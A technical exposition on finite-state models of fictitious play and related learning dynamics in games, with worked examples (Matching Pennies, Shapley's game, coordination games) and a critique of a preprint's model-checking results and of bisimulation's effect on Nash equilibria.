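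Some leads can recur while others grow in the same loop. In the variant of the coordination game with a worthless third action a3, player 2's lead of a1 over a2 recurs every two rounds, while the lead of a1 over a3 grows by 1. In general, a loop lasts if, over one lap, the leads among the actions in use return to their old values and no unused action gains on them. For two players, this condition is another form of the loop test that also shows when a temporary loop will end. In the game with the safe action c, player 1's lead of b1 over c on successive laps is 0.0065, 0.0035, 0.0005 and −0.0025. The lead falls by 0.003 a lap, so one lap is enough to predict the switch to c in round 9.

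### Which processes have no exact finite model

In a finite deterministic model, every state has one successor, so every path eventually revisits a state and then repeats the same cycle. Such a model can therefore produce only eventually periodic sequences of joint actions. Adding probabilities does not remove this restriction, because bisimulation would force all successors of a state into one class.

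Conversely, if the joint actions eventually become periodic, grouping the learning states by the sequence of joint actions still to come gives an exact finite model. This works because there are finitely many such sequences, and states in the same group have successors in the same group. A deterministic learning process therefore has an exact finite model if and only if its joint actions are eventually periodic. If the process starts with a lottery, this condition applies to each branch.

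Matching Pennies is a simple game without such a model. Each player chooses heads (H) or tails (T). Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Player 1's lead of H over T starts at 0.3, and player 2's lead of T over H starts at 0.2. Both players use exact best response throughout.

| Run | Joint action | Leads at the start of the run | Rounds | Combined size of the leads |
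|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (H, T) | 0.3, 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (T, T) | −0.7, 1.2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | (T, H) | −2.7, −0.8 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | (H, H) | 0.3, −3.8 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 5 | (H, T) | 4.3, 0.2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | (T, T) | −0.7, 5.2 | 6 | 5.9 |

Every run is one round longer than the one before. When a player switches, that player's lead has just crossed zero and has some size m between 0 and 1. If the next run lasts n rounds, the same lead grows to m + n. It then takes n + 1 rounds to shrink back past zero. Its size is then 1 − m, which is again between 0 and 1, so the argument repeats.

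In eventually periodic play, a run either lasts forever or is no longer than the repeating block. Here every run ends, but their lengths are unbounded, so no exact finite model exists. The players are still learning well by the usual standards. Each joint action's share of the rounds approaches a quarter, and both players' beliefs approach the equilibrium of one half.

### Optimistic fictitious play

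A small change to the learning rule makes the model finite. In optimistic fictitious play, a player counts the latest round twice when choosing the next action, guessing that the opponent will repeat its last action. The learning state must then include the leads and the last joint action. From the same starting leads, Matching Pennies now goes as follows.

| After round | Last joint action | Leads | Leads with the last change added again | Next joint action |
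|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (H, T) | −0.7, 1.2 | −1.7, 2.2 | (T, T) |
| 2 | (T, T) | −1.7, 0.2 | −2.7, −0.8 | (T, H) |
| 3 | (T, H) | −0.7, −0.8 | 0.3, −1.8 | (H, H) |
| 4 | (H, H) | 0.3, 0.2 | 1.3, 1.2 | (H, T) |
| 5 | (H, T) | −0.7, 1.2 | −1.7, 2.2 | (T, T) |

The fifth row repeats the first, so the players go round a loop of four states for ever.

Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism Without Regularization*, prove a general result about regret that explains this. Regret is how much more the players would have earned in total if each had used the best single action throughout. In every zero-sum game with two actions per player and a unique equilibrium that uses all of them, the regret of optimistic fictitious play never exceeds a constant, no matter how the players break ties.

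The proof tracks what the paper calls the energy, the sum, over both players, of the highest total that any single action would have earned. In a zero-sum game the players' actual earnings cancel out, so the energy equals the regret. Matching Pennies becomes zero-sum if we subtract one half from every payoff, which leaves the leads unchanged, and its energy is then half the combined size of the leads. Under ordinary fictitious play, the energy rises only when a player switches, because the player acts on the old lead for one round too long. After 10,000 rounds the players are in run 141 and the regret is about 70. Under optimistic play, Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that once the energy passes a threshold, the predicted and true leads give the same joint action, so a step cannot raise the energy. In the loop above, the energy never exceeds 0.95.

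The process has a finite model if we also assume that payoffs are rational and that players break ties in a fixed order. In these games the energy is at least a fixed positive multiple of each lead's size, so bounded energy means bounded leads. Rational payoffs place the leads on a grid, and there are only four possible last joint actions, so the process has only finitely many states. Fixed tie-breaking makes it deterministic, so it must be eventually periodic. If the players broke ties at random or by a rule that depended on the whole history, this argument would fail, although the regret would still be bounded.

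The stated bound is 8A(1 + 2A/g)², where A is the largest absolute value of any entry in the matrix and g is the smallest difference between two entries. The bound is undefined for matrices with equal entries, such as Matching Pennies, because g is then zero. An earlier step in the proof gives the bound 8A(1 + ρ₁ + ρ₂)². For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), shifted so that ad = bc, the two ratios are ρ₁ = (d − c)/(a − b) and ρ₂ = (d − b)/(a − c). In Matching Pennies both ratios are 1 and A is one half, so this earlier bound is 36. The theorem therefore covers the game, and only the final simplification of the bound fails.

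That simplification can also fail when all the entries differ. It requires that neither ratio exceed A/g, but for the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−3, 3), ρ₁ is 3 and A/g is 1.5, so the constant with the ratios is the one to use.

An energy of at most 36 allows about 10,400 pairs of leads in Matching Pennies, or about 41,000 states counting the last joint action. The actual loop has only four states. So the theorem guarantees that a search will end, but we can't tell much from its constant about how soon.

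For larger zero-sum games, the only evidence is experimental. Lazarsfeld and colleagues averaged regret over 100 random starts, each run for 10,000 rounds. On random games with 50 actions per player, regret was 177 under ordinary fictitious play and 13 under the optimistic version. On a 15-action version of rock-paper-scissors, the figures were about 236 and 2.9, respectively. If these low values reflect a true bound, the grid argument would carry over at least to games whose equilibrium uses every action.

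Regret can also show that a learning process has no finite model. If play eventually repeats, as it must in a finite deterministic model, the difference between any fixed action's payoff and the actual payoff is the same in every cycle. Regret then either stays bounded or grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it cannot grow like the square root of that number, as it does in ordinary Matching Pennies. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that when the players take turns in Matching Pennies, regret grows at least this fast from nearly all starting points. In their simulations it grows at roughly this rate, which suggests that taking turns does not produce a finite model.

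Two results from 2026 achieve constant regret far more widely, but they do not give finite models. *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) proves it for every two-player game when both players use a smoothed optimistic rule with a small enough learning rate. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism*, cover any number of players. In both methods the players choose mixed strategies that vary continuously, so the leads change by a different amount each round and do not stay on a grid. Even when the leads are bounded, there are therefore infinitely many possible states.

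### Shapley's game

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published the first example of a game in which fictitious play fails to approach an equilibrium. Qu and colleagues used this version of it as a test case:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| b2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| b3 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Qu and colleagues state that the game has two mixed equilibria. In one, the players choose (b1, a1), (b2, a2) and (b3, a3) equally often, and in the other they cycle through six joint actions. Neither is a Nash equilibrium, because a Nash equilibrium consists of an independent mixed strategy for each player. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3 and expect to earn 1/3 per round.

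There is no other equilibrium. Suppose that player 2 never plays a2 in some equilibrium. Then b1 gives player 1 a payoff of zero while some other action gives a positive payoff, so player 1 never plays b1. Action a3 has a positive payoff only against b1, so player 2 never plays a3 either and always plays a1. Player 1's best response is b3, but player 2 would then do better by playing a2, a contradiction. By symmetry, the same argument applies to a1 and a3. Player 2 therefore uses all three actions and must be indifferent between them, which requires player 1 to play each action with probability 1/3. Since player 1 also uses all three actions, player 1 must be indifferent too, so player 2 plays each with probability 1/3.

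The tool finds a finite loop when all the starting weights are 1/3. Every action ties at first, so both players pick their first action, (b1, a1). Next they play (b3, a3). Then b2 and b3 tie for player 1, and a2 and a3 tie for player 2, so both pick the lower-numbered action and play (b2, a2). Each action has now appeared once, all the leads are back at zero, and the loop starts again. The players' beliefs are correct on average, but every joint action in the loop is on the diagonal and pays both of them nothing.

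Many unequal starting weights also produce this loop, although Qu and colleagues write that only equal weights can. Suppose player 1 starts with weights of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 on a1, a2 and a3, and player 2 with 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31 on b1, b2 and b3. Under best response they play (b3, a3), (b2, a2) and (b1, a1), after which every weight has risen by exactly 1. No ties occur, so the loop does not depend on how ties are broken. Any starting weights that fall from the first action to the third for both players have the same effect. Like the alternation in the coordination game, the loop would break if one of the 1s were 1.001.

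When the weights are equal, the opening lottery picks each of the nine joint actions with probability 1/9. Three openings lie on the diagonal and end in the three-step loop. The other six, with a combined probability of 2/3, lead to the cycle of six joint actions, on which Qu and colleagues report that the tool does not terminate. The table shows how many rounds each joint action lasts during the first three laps after the opening (b1, a2).

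| Lap | (b1, a2) | (b1, a3) | (b2, a3) | (b2, a1) | (b3, a1) | (b3, a2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 23 | 35 | 52 | 77 | 114 | 168 |
| 3 | 247 | 363 | 533 | 782 | 1147 | 1682 |

From the fourth run on, each run's length is the sum of the lengths of the runs one and three places before it, plus 2. For example, 15 = 10 + 3 + 2. The fourth run shows why. Player 1 switches from b2 to b3 when the weight on a1 overtakes the weight on a3. The first run put a2 ahead of a1 by the length of that run, the second brought a3 level with a2, and the third increased a3's lead over a1. The fourth run has to close a gap equal to the first and third runs combined, and it lasts 2 steps longer because a player keeps the current action when weights tie.

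Eventually, each run is about 1.466 times as long as the one before (the solution of g³ = g² + 1), and each lap takes about 9.9 times as long as the last. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) confirms in a long simulation that the runs grow exponentially.

The cycle's runs never stop growing, so it has no exact finite model, and a program that stopped and reported one would be wrong. Qu and colleagues attribute the failure to terminate to the cycle's irregular shape, but the shape is quite regular.

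### Keeping the order and dropping the timing

Stutter equivalence, which ignores how many steps in a row a label repeats, still gives a coarser model of the cycle in Shapley's game, a loop of six states. The loop correctly shows that (b1, a3) always follows (b1, a2), that all six joint actions keep recurring, and that the players never return to the diagonal, but it does not show how many steps any of this takes.

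It also gives the wrong long-run frequencies. In a loop of six states, each joint action would take up a sixth of the rounds. The actual shares never settle, because the current run is always a large part of everything played so far. Given the growth rate above, each joint action's share keeps swinging between about 5 and 35 per cent, and a player's belief in each opposing action between about 13 and 59 per cent. Each player's average payoff swings between about 0.41 and 0.59 per round, so it stays above the equilibrium payoff of 1/3.

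In Matching Pennies, the stutter quotient is a loop of four states, which suggests, correctly as it happens, that each occurs a quarter of the time. The runs grow by one round at a time, so each becomes a negligible part of the total. The two loops alone do not show that only this one gives the right frequencies.

A proof is still needed that the joint actions keep repeating in the same order. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a method for best-response dynamics, a continuous-time version of fictitious play. While the players hold one joint action, each action's total payoff grows at a constant rate. The time until a player switches is therefore the current action's lead over the next one, divided by the rate at which that lead shrinks. This makes the total payoffs at the switch a linear function of the total payoffs when the players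 began holding that joint action, so a full cycle of joint actions multiplies them by a single matrix.

The cycle attracts an open set of starting points if this matrix has a dominant eigenvalue whose eigenvector, when traced through one lap, gives the right joint action at each stage and a positive length for every run. The eigenvalue is then greater than 1 and is the factor by which the laps grow, about 9.9 in Shapley's game. A computer can check these conditions for a given cycle in polynomial time. Ordinary fictitious play proceeds in discrete rounds, so each switch can come up to one round late. This delay matters less as the runs grow, so the test should be a good guide there too.

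Cycles of four joint actions are an exception. Biggar and Papadimitriou show that for these cycles the matrix returns the relevant payoffs exactly to their starting values, and that the cycle persists if and only if its actions are those of a Nash equilibrium. Matching Pennies is therefore periodic in continuous time, with runs of constant length, so the runs grow longer only because the game is played in discrete rounds.

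Sometimes even the order of play never becomes periodic. The process then has no finite deterministic stutter quotient, because such a quotient can produce only an eventually periodic order. *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) studies a family of games, including Shapley's, in which play passes from periodic to chaotic as one payoff varies. *Fictitious Play in 3×3 games* shows that many periodic paths are not drawn to the Shapley cycle, even where that cycle attracts an open set of starting points.

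### Questions that no program can always answer

The results so far use a separate argument for each game. For some learning rules, no general method can exist. The evidence concerns the replicator dynamic, in which the probability of each action grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the player's average payoff. This dynamic is a smooth, continuous-time process related to fictitious play.

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, prove that the replicator dynamic on two-player games can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system arbitrarily closely. Their examples include the Lorenz attractor, a standard illustration of chaos. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, build on this to prove a result about computation. They start from a known system of polynomial equations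 on a 17-dimensional sphere that can simulate any computer program. They extend the system to the surrounding space so that every path is drawn back to the sphere, and shift it so that all its coordinates are positive. They then embed it exactly in the replicator dynamic of one fixed game.

In that game, the players reach a certain set of strategies if and only if the simulated program halts. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts, so none can decide in general whether the players reach the set. A method that always produced a finite model with correct answers about reachability would decide this, so none exists for this learning rule.

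We can learn little about small games from the theorem, because its upper bound on the number of actions needed is about 10¹⁷, though Andrade and colleagues think this is probably far too high. The theorem also relies on continuous time and exact real numbers. For multiplicative weights, the usual version that runs in rounds, they can simulate only programs with a known limit on their running time, and they leave the general case open. Neither paper settles the question for fictitious play with rational payoffs, where the leads move on a grid.

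### The response graph as a finite summary

The response graph, also known as the preference graph, is an approximate model of the learning process. Its nodes are the joint actions. An arrow leads from one to another if they differ in only one player's action and that player does at least as well after the change. A sink component is the graph's counterpart of a BSCC. The graph is always finite, and Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) show in *Swim till You Sink* that a computer can find its sink components in time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table. If the game is given more compactly, as a network of local interactions, the task is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means intractable.

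Hakim and colleagues also turn the graph into a Markov chain. They give each arrow a probability proportional to the player's gain, and arrows between tied outcomes a vanishingly small one. The chain describes a noisy replicator dynamic as the noise approaches zero. In the coordination game, it leads from the mismatch (b1, a2) to each of the two equilibria with probability one half. Under fictitious play, both players switch at once from that mismatch, and the graph has no arrow for a simultaneous switch. The graph therefore summarises a different process and is not a quotient of the fictitious-play chain.

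How well the graph summarises the replicator dynamic depends on whether its sinks match the attractors, the minimal sets that draw in all nearby starting points. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) proves that every attractor contains at least one sink, so there are only finitely many attractors. The match is exact in zero-sum games, where the graph has a single sink that, according to *Preference graphs* (2025), completely determines the only attractor.

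Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved the conjecture that sinks and attractors always correspond one to one. The correspondence can fail when a sink contains a local source, a joint action that every player gains by moving away from within some smaller part of the game. The arrows change one action at a time and stay inside the sink, but the replicator dynamic moves all the players at once and can reach a point outside it. Biggar and Papadimitriou construct two-player and three-player games with two sinks and only one attractor.

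They also give a condition under which the mixed strategies that a sink spans form an attractor in a two-player game. The condition covers every two-by-two block of the payoff table that has exactly three of its four joint actions in the sink. In each such block, at the corner opposite the missing one, the gains from moving in must be at least as large as the gains from moving out. The check takes polynomial time.

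In 2026, Biggar and Papadimitriou removed the condition for one important case, where the sink is a simple cycle. Such a sink is an attractor whatever the sizes of the gains and the number of players. They give the example of Shapley's game, where the only sink is the six-step cycle. This requires the joint actions on the diagonal to have strictly lower payoffs than those next to them. In the table that Qu and colleagues used, a player can sometimes move from the cycle to the diagonal without losing any payoff. Such ties count as arrows in both directions, so all nine joint actions form one large sink. If the payoff on the diagonal were −0.01 instead of 0, the six-step cycle would be the only sink. The three-step loop of fictitious play would still exist, but the graph would not show it.

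## What the reduced models measured

Qu and colleagues tried their tool on Shapley's game, where the search never finishes on the six-step cycle. They also tried it on the small coordination game and on another coordination game in which each player has 20 actions. For both coordination games, they report the probability that the players end up in a Pareto-efficient equilibrium, meaning one where no other joint strategy would give every player a higher payoff.

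The players choose by lottery at τ = 1 in the first round and use exact best response afterwards. For the small game, the tool ran each learning rule from 100 random sets of starting beliefs. The larger game also had random starts, but the preprint does not give their number. An iteration is one round of play in the search.

| Learning rule | Small game: states | Iterations | Probability | 20 actions: states | Iterations | Probability |
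|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 9 | 2 | 0.7204 | 2373 | 90 | 0.9969 |
| Geometric | 64 | 57 | 0.8313 | 2678 | 7 | 0.999 |
| Adaptive forgetting | 31 | 24 | 0.6666 | 2271 | 32 | 0.9115 |

Geometric fictitious play has the highest probability in both games, and Qu and colleagues conjecture that it has great potential in practice.

### Where the probabilities come from

Nothing is random after the first round, so these probabilities come only from the opening lottery and the draw of starting beliefs. For fictitious play in the small game, we can work out the answer without a model checker.

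If the players' first actions match, they stay in that equilibrium. If not, both switch actions in the next round and mismatch again. The two observations then cancel out, and each player again favours the action their starting beliefs favoured. If both favour the same action, they coordinate from then on. Otherwise, they alternate between the two mismatches forever.

Suppose the starting beliefs are uniformly distributed. Half the time both players favour the same number, and coordination is certain. Otherwise they coordinate only if exactly one of them opens with the action it does not favour. At τ = 1 a player opens with its favoured action with an average probability of ln((1 + e)/2), or about 0.620, so the chance of a match is 2 × 0.620 × 0.380 = 0.471. The total is

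1/2 + 1/2 × 0.471 = 0.736.

With 100 random starts the standard error is about 0.027, so the reported 0.7204 is what we should expect.

The total depends strongly on the temperature. At τ = 0.01, which Qu and colleagues use in their worked example, the same calculation would give only 0.507. That drop of 0.23 is larger than the gap between the best and worst learning rules in the small game.

The advantage of geometric fictitious play may also come more from the starting weights than from forgetting. Suppose player 1 starts with a belief of 0.9 in a1, player 2 starts with a belief of 0.3 in b1, and they open with (b1, a2). Under fictitious play the starting weights add up to 1, so a single observation counts as much as all the player's prior belief. Both players switch immediately and alternate forever. Under the geometric rule with α = 0.1, beliefs change more slowly. Player 2 switches after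 four rounds, while player 1 still prefers b1, and they coordinate. But fictitious play would do the same here if its starting weights added up to 9.

The preprint does not report α either. Nearly every starting point leads to coordination when α is close to 0, but only about half do when it is close to 1. The score of 0.8313 therefore applies to one unknown setting of the rule.

### State counts without a baseline

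Qu and colleagues give no state counts for an unreduced model, and they report only that most runs took a fraction of a second, without giving specific running times. As a rough baseline, an unreduced search of d rounds can generate at most 1 + 4d states in the small game and 1 + 400d in the larger one, because every state after the opening has one successor.

Geometric fictitious play with 20 actions can reach at most 2801 states in seven rounds. The tool kept 2678, so merging removed at most 4 per cent. For ordinary fictitious play, the maximum at 90 rounds is 36,001 states and the tool kept 2373, so merging may have removed a much larger share. In both cases, the main benefit of merging is that it makes the search end.

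The entry of nine states in two iterations is puzzling because two rounds can generate at most nine states, so none could have been merged. For the starting weights 0.511 and 0.489, applying the relation by hand also gives nine states, but the last appears only after round 4. The two columns may count rounds differently.

State counts are also a poor guide to speed. *STAMINA* (Neupane, Myers and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool that cuts off the unlikely parts of an infinite Markov chain, and compares it with an older tool, INFAMY, on the same models. In a model of a server that polls 12 stations, STAMINA kept about a quarter as many states as INFAMY but took eight times as long.

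### The 20-action game and its temporary cycle

In the larger game, both players always receive the same reward. The highest payoff, 1.2099, appears in 16 cells of the printed table, and each is an efficient equilibrium. Four other cells, from (b2, a1) to (b5, a4), are equilibria but have a payoff of only 1. A "convergence probability" of 0.9969 therefore means the players nearly always reach one of 16 equally good outcomes.

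The temporary cycle of more than 500 rounds mentioned earlier runs between (b20, a6) and (b6, a19). The payoffs suggest why it lasts so long and then breaks. (The heading a6 stands over the fifth column of the printed table, because an earlier heading runs a3 and a4 together. If a6 meant the sixth column, the cycle would break up within about 20 rounds.)

| | a6 | a19 |
|---|---|---|
| b6 | 1.2099 | 0 |
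| b20 | 0.95594 | 1.2099 |

The players fail to coordinate on either of two efficient equilibria, (b6, a6) and (b20, a19). A round of (b20, a6) lowers player 1's payoff lead of b20 over b6 by 0.25396 and raises player 2's payoff lead of a19 over a6 by the same amount. A round of (b6, a19) raises player 1's lead by 1.2099 and lowers player 2's by the same amount. The sum of the two leads therefore stays constant while the mismatch lasts.

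The players mismatch as long as their leads have opposite signs. They coordinate once player 1's lead falls between zero and the sum of the two leads, because both leads then have the same sign. Player 1's lead varies over a range of about 1.46, so if the sum is 0.003, it takes roughly 500 rounds to fall in that interval. The closer the starting leads are to exact opposites, the longer the cycle lasts. But the payoffs are multiples of 0.00001, so the cycle must end within about 73,000 rounds unless the sum is smaller than 0.00002.

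### What a depth limit leaves open

The search limited to 100 rounds stopped before finding the equilibrium that appeared when the limit was 3000. Its result was inconclusive rather than wrong, because it did not classify the cycle as permanent, but it could be misread as a failure to coordinate.

Neupane and colleagues avoid this by reporting a lower and an upper bound. STAMINA sends every path that it cuts off to an absorbing state. The probability computed for the property is then the lower bound, and adding the probability of reaching the absorbing state gives the upper bound. For the failure rate of a genetic switch, a first pass gave bounds of 0 and 0.6975, and a deeper search narrowed them to 0.0131 and 0.0136.

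The termination state in the Sheffield tool could serve the same purpose, but Qu and colleagues report a single probability for each rule and give no depth limit for the 20-action game. We therefore can't tell how much of the missing 0.0031 for fictitious play comes from players who settle on an inferior equilibrium and how much comes from unfinished searches. STAMINA's own stopping rule would not help, because it abandons a path when its probability drops below a threshold, and each path's probability stays the same after the opening lottery.

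No moderate limit is safe for all games of this kind. When players have identical payoffs, their beliefs under fictitious play always converge to an equilibrium, but Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, construct games in which this takes extremely long. The non-zero payoffs form a spiral that rises by 1 at each step towards the only equilibrium, and the players have to visit every step. Here is the version with four actions per player:

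| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The players start in the bottom left corner. Each new step gains only 1 more per round than the previous one, which has already accumulated payoffs, so every stage takes much longer than the last. If ties go to the lowest-numbered action, the players first choose the equilibrium, with a payoff of 7, in round 990. For n actions, Panageas and colleagues prove that the number of rounds grows at least as fast as 4ⁿ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴, which is about 3 × 10³⁰ for n = 20. A random start reduces their bound on the expected time only by a factor of n².

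Convergence can take even longer with more players. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) gives a game with two actions per player in which the convergence time is doubly exponential in the number of players. Qu and colleagues name extending their tool to games with more players as a next step.

### The disagreement over the 20-action game

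The larger game is adapted from *On the Approximation Performance of Fictitious Play in Finite Games* (Goldberg, Savani and colleagues, 2011), which used a family of such games to show how badly fictitious play can perform. Qu and colleagues found that fictitious play nearly always reached an efficient equilibrium, but their experiment does not support their conclusion that the earlier results are "not always correct".

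Goldberg and colleagues prove a worst-case result for a game in which both players start with action 1 and always choose the same action as each other. The best reply to most actions is the next one up, so the players move up the list and then cycle through its second half for ever, in blocks that grow geometrically. If payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a player's overall mix of past actions always earns almost 1/2 less than a best response would. The proof requires a large number of actions, and the 20-action game only illustrates the construction. The theorem concerns one specific start, so good results from random starting beliefs cannot refute it.

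The two teams also studied different games. In the original, one player's payoff table is the transpose of the other's. If one player is a step ahead of the other, the leader typically earns slightly more than 1 and the follower earns nothing. Goldberg and colleagues point out that this game has no pure equilibrium. Fictitious play therefore cannot settle on any joint action, whatever the starting beliefs, because a joint action that players repeat forever must be an equilibrium. Qu and colleagues gave both players the leader's reward, which turns the cells where one player is a step ahead into efficient equilibria.

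In this altered game, the original start would have led to a poor result. If both players open with action 1 and have no other evidence, player 1's best reply is b2, while player 2 is indifferent and stays with a1. They then play (b2, a1) forever and earn 1 per round instead of 1.2099.

The preprint also misdescribes the theorem by Goldberg and colleagues, which puts an upper limit of about 1/2 on how far a player falls short of a best response. Qu and colleagues say it guarantees convergence to a solution worth at most 1/2 less than the efficient equilibrium, but the main example Goldberg and colleagues give never converges.

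### Earlier comparisons of learning rules

In the 2014 comparison of five rules on the small coordination game, the Kalman-filter version won and adaptive forgetting reached an efficient equilibrium least often. Smyrnakis and colleagues published the results as a bar chart and gave no numbers in the text. Adaptive forgetting's low rank is consistent with its 0.6666 in the later table.

In the 2015 study by Smyrnakis and colleagues, the two players could use different rules. The study paired fictitious play, geometric fictitious play, regret matching and spatial adaptive play, and ran each pair 100 times, with random initial conditions, on five games: a symmetric game, the prisoners' dilemma, hawk and dove, a coordination game and a leader-follower game. Each pair's score was the sum of its convergence probabilities in the five games, so the maximum was 5. Geometric fictitious play paired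 with regret matching scored highest, above all the pairs in which both players used the same rule.

This sum mixes results that mean different things. Hawk and dove has no efficient equilibrium by the study's definition, so the score there counts convergence to either of two inefficient ones. In the prisoners' dilemma, defecting is the best response to every belief, so ordinary and geometric fictitious play must score the same from the second round on. The study gives neither the individual probabilities nor any margin of error, so it is hard to know whether the winning pair was clearly better.

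Success on five small games is also weak evidence of how regret matching scales. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) proves that the number of rounds regret matching needs can grow exponentially or faster with the number of actions when both players use it and move simultaneously, even if their rewards are identical.

In discussing their results, Qu and colleagues state that two variants of regret matching did better than the other rules on the small coordination game and much worse on the 20-action game. Neither variant appears in their tables, so they report no numbers to support this claim.

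### Which figures depend on the merging conditions

The gaps in the merging conditions affect some figures more than others. The 0.7204 for fictitious play in the small game is unaffected, because the calculation above reproduces it without merging any states. The geometric rule's 0.8313 depends on little more than players staying at an equilibrium once they reach it, because the tool cannot merge different branches of the small game under this rule. For adaptive forgetting, nobody has shown that a loop will last if it passes the test, so the true probability may be higher than 0.6666.

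Wrongly closing a loop can only make the reported probability too low, because it treats a temporary cycle as a permanent failure. It does not add false successes, since two players who reach an efficient pure equilibrium by best response stay there. Wrongly merging states from different branches can make the probability too high or too low. This second error matters most in the 20-action game, where the lottery creates 400 branches.

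All three figures for that game therefore depend on conditions that have no valid proof. Checking them would take little computation, since following each of the 400 openings for 3000 rounds takes 1.2 million rounds per set of starting beliefs. A program could stop a branch as soon as best response brings the players to a pure equilibrium, and count any branch still running after 3000 rounds as unresolved.

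## Whether merging states preserves Nash equilibria

The probabilities in the previous section measure how often learning players reach an equilibrium of the game they play in each round. Whether (b1, a1) is such an equilibrium depends only on the payoff table, so a program can label states with the answer. Merging bisimilar states then leaves the probability of reaching a state with that label unchanged. Theorem 1 of the 2016 preprint, on players staying in an equilibrium, also concerns equilibria of the one-round game.

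A separate question is whether the players would want to keep to their learning rules, meaning that the rules form a Nash equilibrium of the game made up of all the rounds. A strategy in this game specifies an action for every possible history.

After the opening (b1, a2) in the coordination game, two players who use fictitious play mismatch in every round. If player 1 kept choosing b1 instead, player 2 would choose a1 from the second round on, and both would then earn 1 per round. Fictitious play by both players is therefore not an equilibrium of the longer game after this opening, even though their beliefs approach an equilibrium of the one-round game. The Markov chain has no transition for player 1's better plan.

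### Leaving the players' choices open

To study deviations, we need a model that keeps every action a player could take. A concurrent game structure has labelled states, a list of actions for each player in each state, and a rule that gives the next state for every joint action. Bisimilar states must also allow the same joint actions, and each joint action must lead from them to bisimilar states.

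Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues (2018), in *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance*, asked whether bisimilar games have the same Nash equilibria. In their games, each player has a goal that is either achieved or not, and strategies are deterministic. They found that the answer depends on what players can base their actions on. When strategies depend on the history of states, as they usually do in computer science, a game with three or more players can have an equilibrium while a bisimilar game has none.

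### Three players and a lost punishment

In the counterexample, player 1 wants p to become true at some point, player 2 wants q to become true at some point, and player 3 wants neither to ever be true. Players 1 and 2 choose between actions a and b. Player 3 has four actions, a, b, a′ and b′, but these have no effect in the first round.

If players 1 and 2 both open with a, the game goes to a final state where p and q are false for ever. If only player 1 switches to b, it goes to a state s₁, and if only player 2 does, it goes to s₁′. The second round works in the same way from both states, and it settles the game:

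| Player 3 chooses | Result |
|---|---|
| a or b | p becomes true if player 1 chose the other letter; otherwise p and q stay false |
| a′ or b′ | q becomes true if player 2 chose the other letter; otherwise p and q stay false |

This game has an equilibrium in which players 1 and 2 open with a, and player 3 plans to choose a′ in s₁ and b in s₁′. If player 1 deviates, the game reaches s₁, where a′ makes p impossible. If player 2 deviates, it reaches s₁′, where b makes q impossible. Neither player gains by deviating, and player 3 already achieves its goal.

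The states s₁ and s₁′ have identical futures, so a model checker would normally merge them. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that merging identical subtrees is one of the simplest optimisations, and that tools routinely do it to encode a model compactly. The merged game is bisimilar to the original and satisfies the same temporal formulas, but it has no Nash equilibrium.

Some player always gains by deviating. If p or q becomes true, player 3 could have prevented it by matching the right player's letter. If both stay false, player 3 still has only one plan for the merged state. When that plan is a or b, player 1 can make sure the game reaches the merged state and choose the other letter. When it is a′ or b′, player 2 can do the same. In the original game, player 3 could tell from the state whom to punish, and merging removed that information.

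Randomised strategies would only partly solve this. The game ends after two rounds, and every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, so the merged game would have one. But the original game has an equilibrium in which player 3 is certain to succeed, and the merged game would still have no such equilibrium. Any plan for the merged state gives positive probability to a or b, or to a′ or b′, which gives player 1 or player 2 some chance of success.

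Gutierrez and colleagues add that the negative result holds for stronger kinds of equilibrium, including subgame-perfect equilibrium, where the strategies must also form an equilibrium from every later point in the game. This example does not show that, because without randomness the second round on its own has no equilibrium, so neither game has a subgame-perfect one.

### Strategies that survive merging

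Three other kinds of strategy avoid the problem.

If strategies depend on past joint actions, player 3 can see who deviated even after the merge, and both games have an equilibrium. Bisimilar games allow the same sequences of joint actions, so the players have the same strategies in both, and the same strategies produce the same play. A deviation that benefits a player in one game therefore benefits that player in the other. The argument holds for numerical rewards that depend on the joint actions as well as for all-or-nothing goals.

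If strategies depend on past labels, player 3 cannot tell s₁ from s₁′ even in the original game. Neither game then has an equilibrium, so merging still preserves whether one exists.

The remaining option lets strategies depend on past states but requires the same action after any two histories that are bisimilar state by state. Gutierrez and colleagues compare this to games of imperfect information, where a player must act the same way in situations it cannot distinguish. Under this option too, neither of the two games has an equilibrium.

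The table below gives their summary for deterministic models. The columns group goals by what they depend on, and "yes" means that bisimilarity preserves Nash equilibria.

| Strategies depend on | Goals about joint actions | Goals about states | Goals about labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past joint actions | yes | yes | yes |
| Past states, any number of players | no | no | no |
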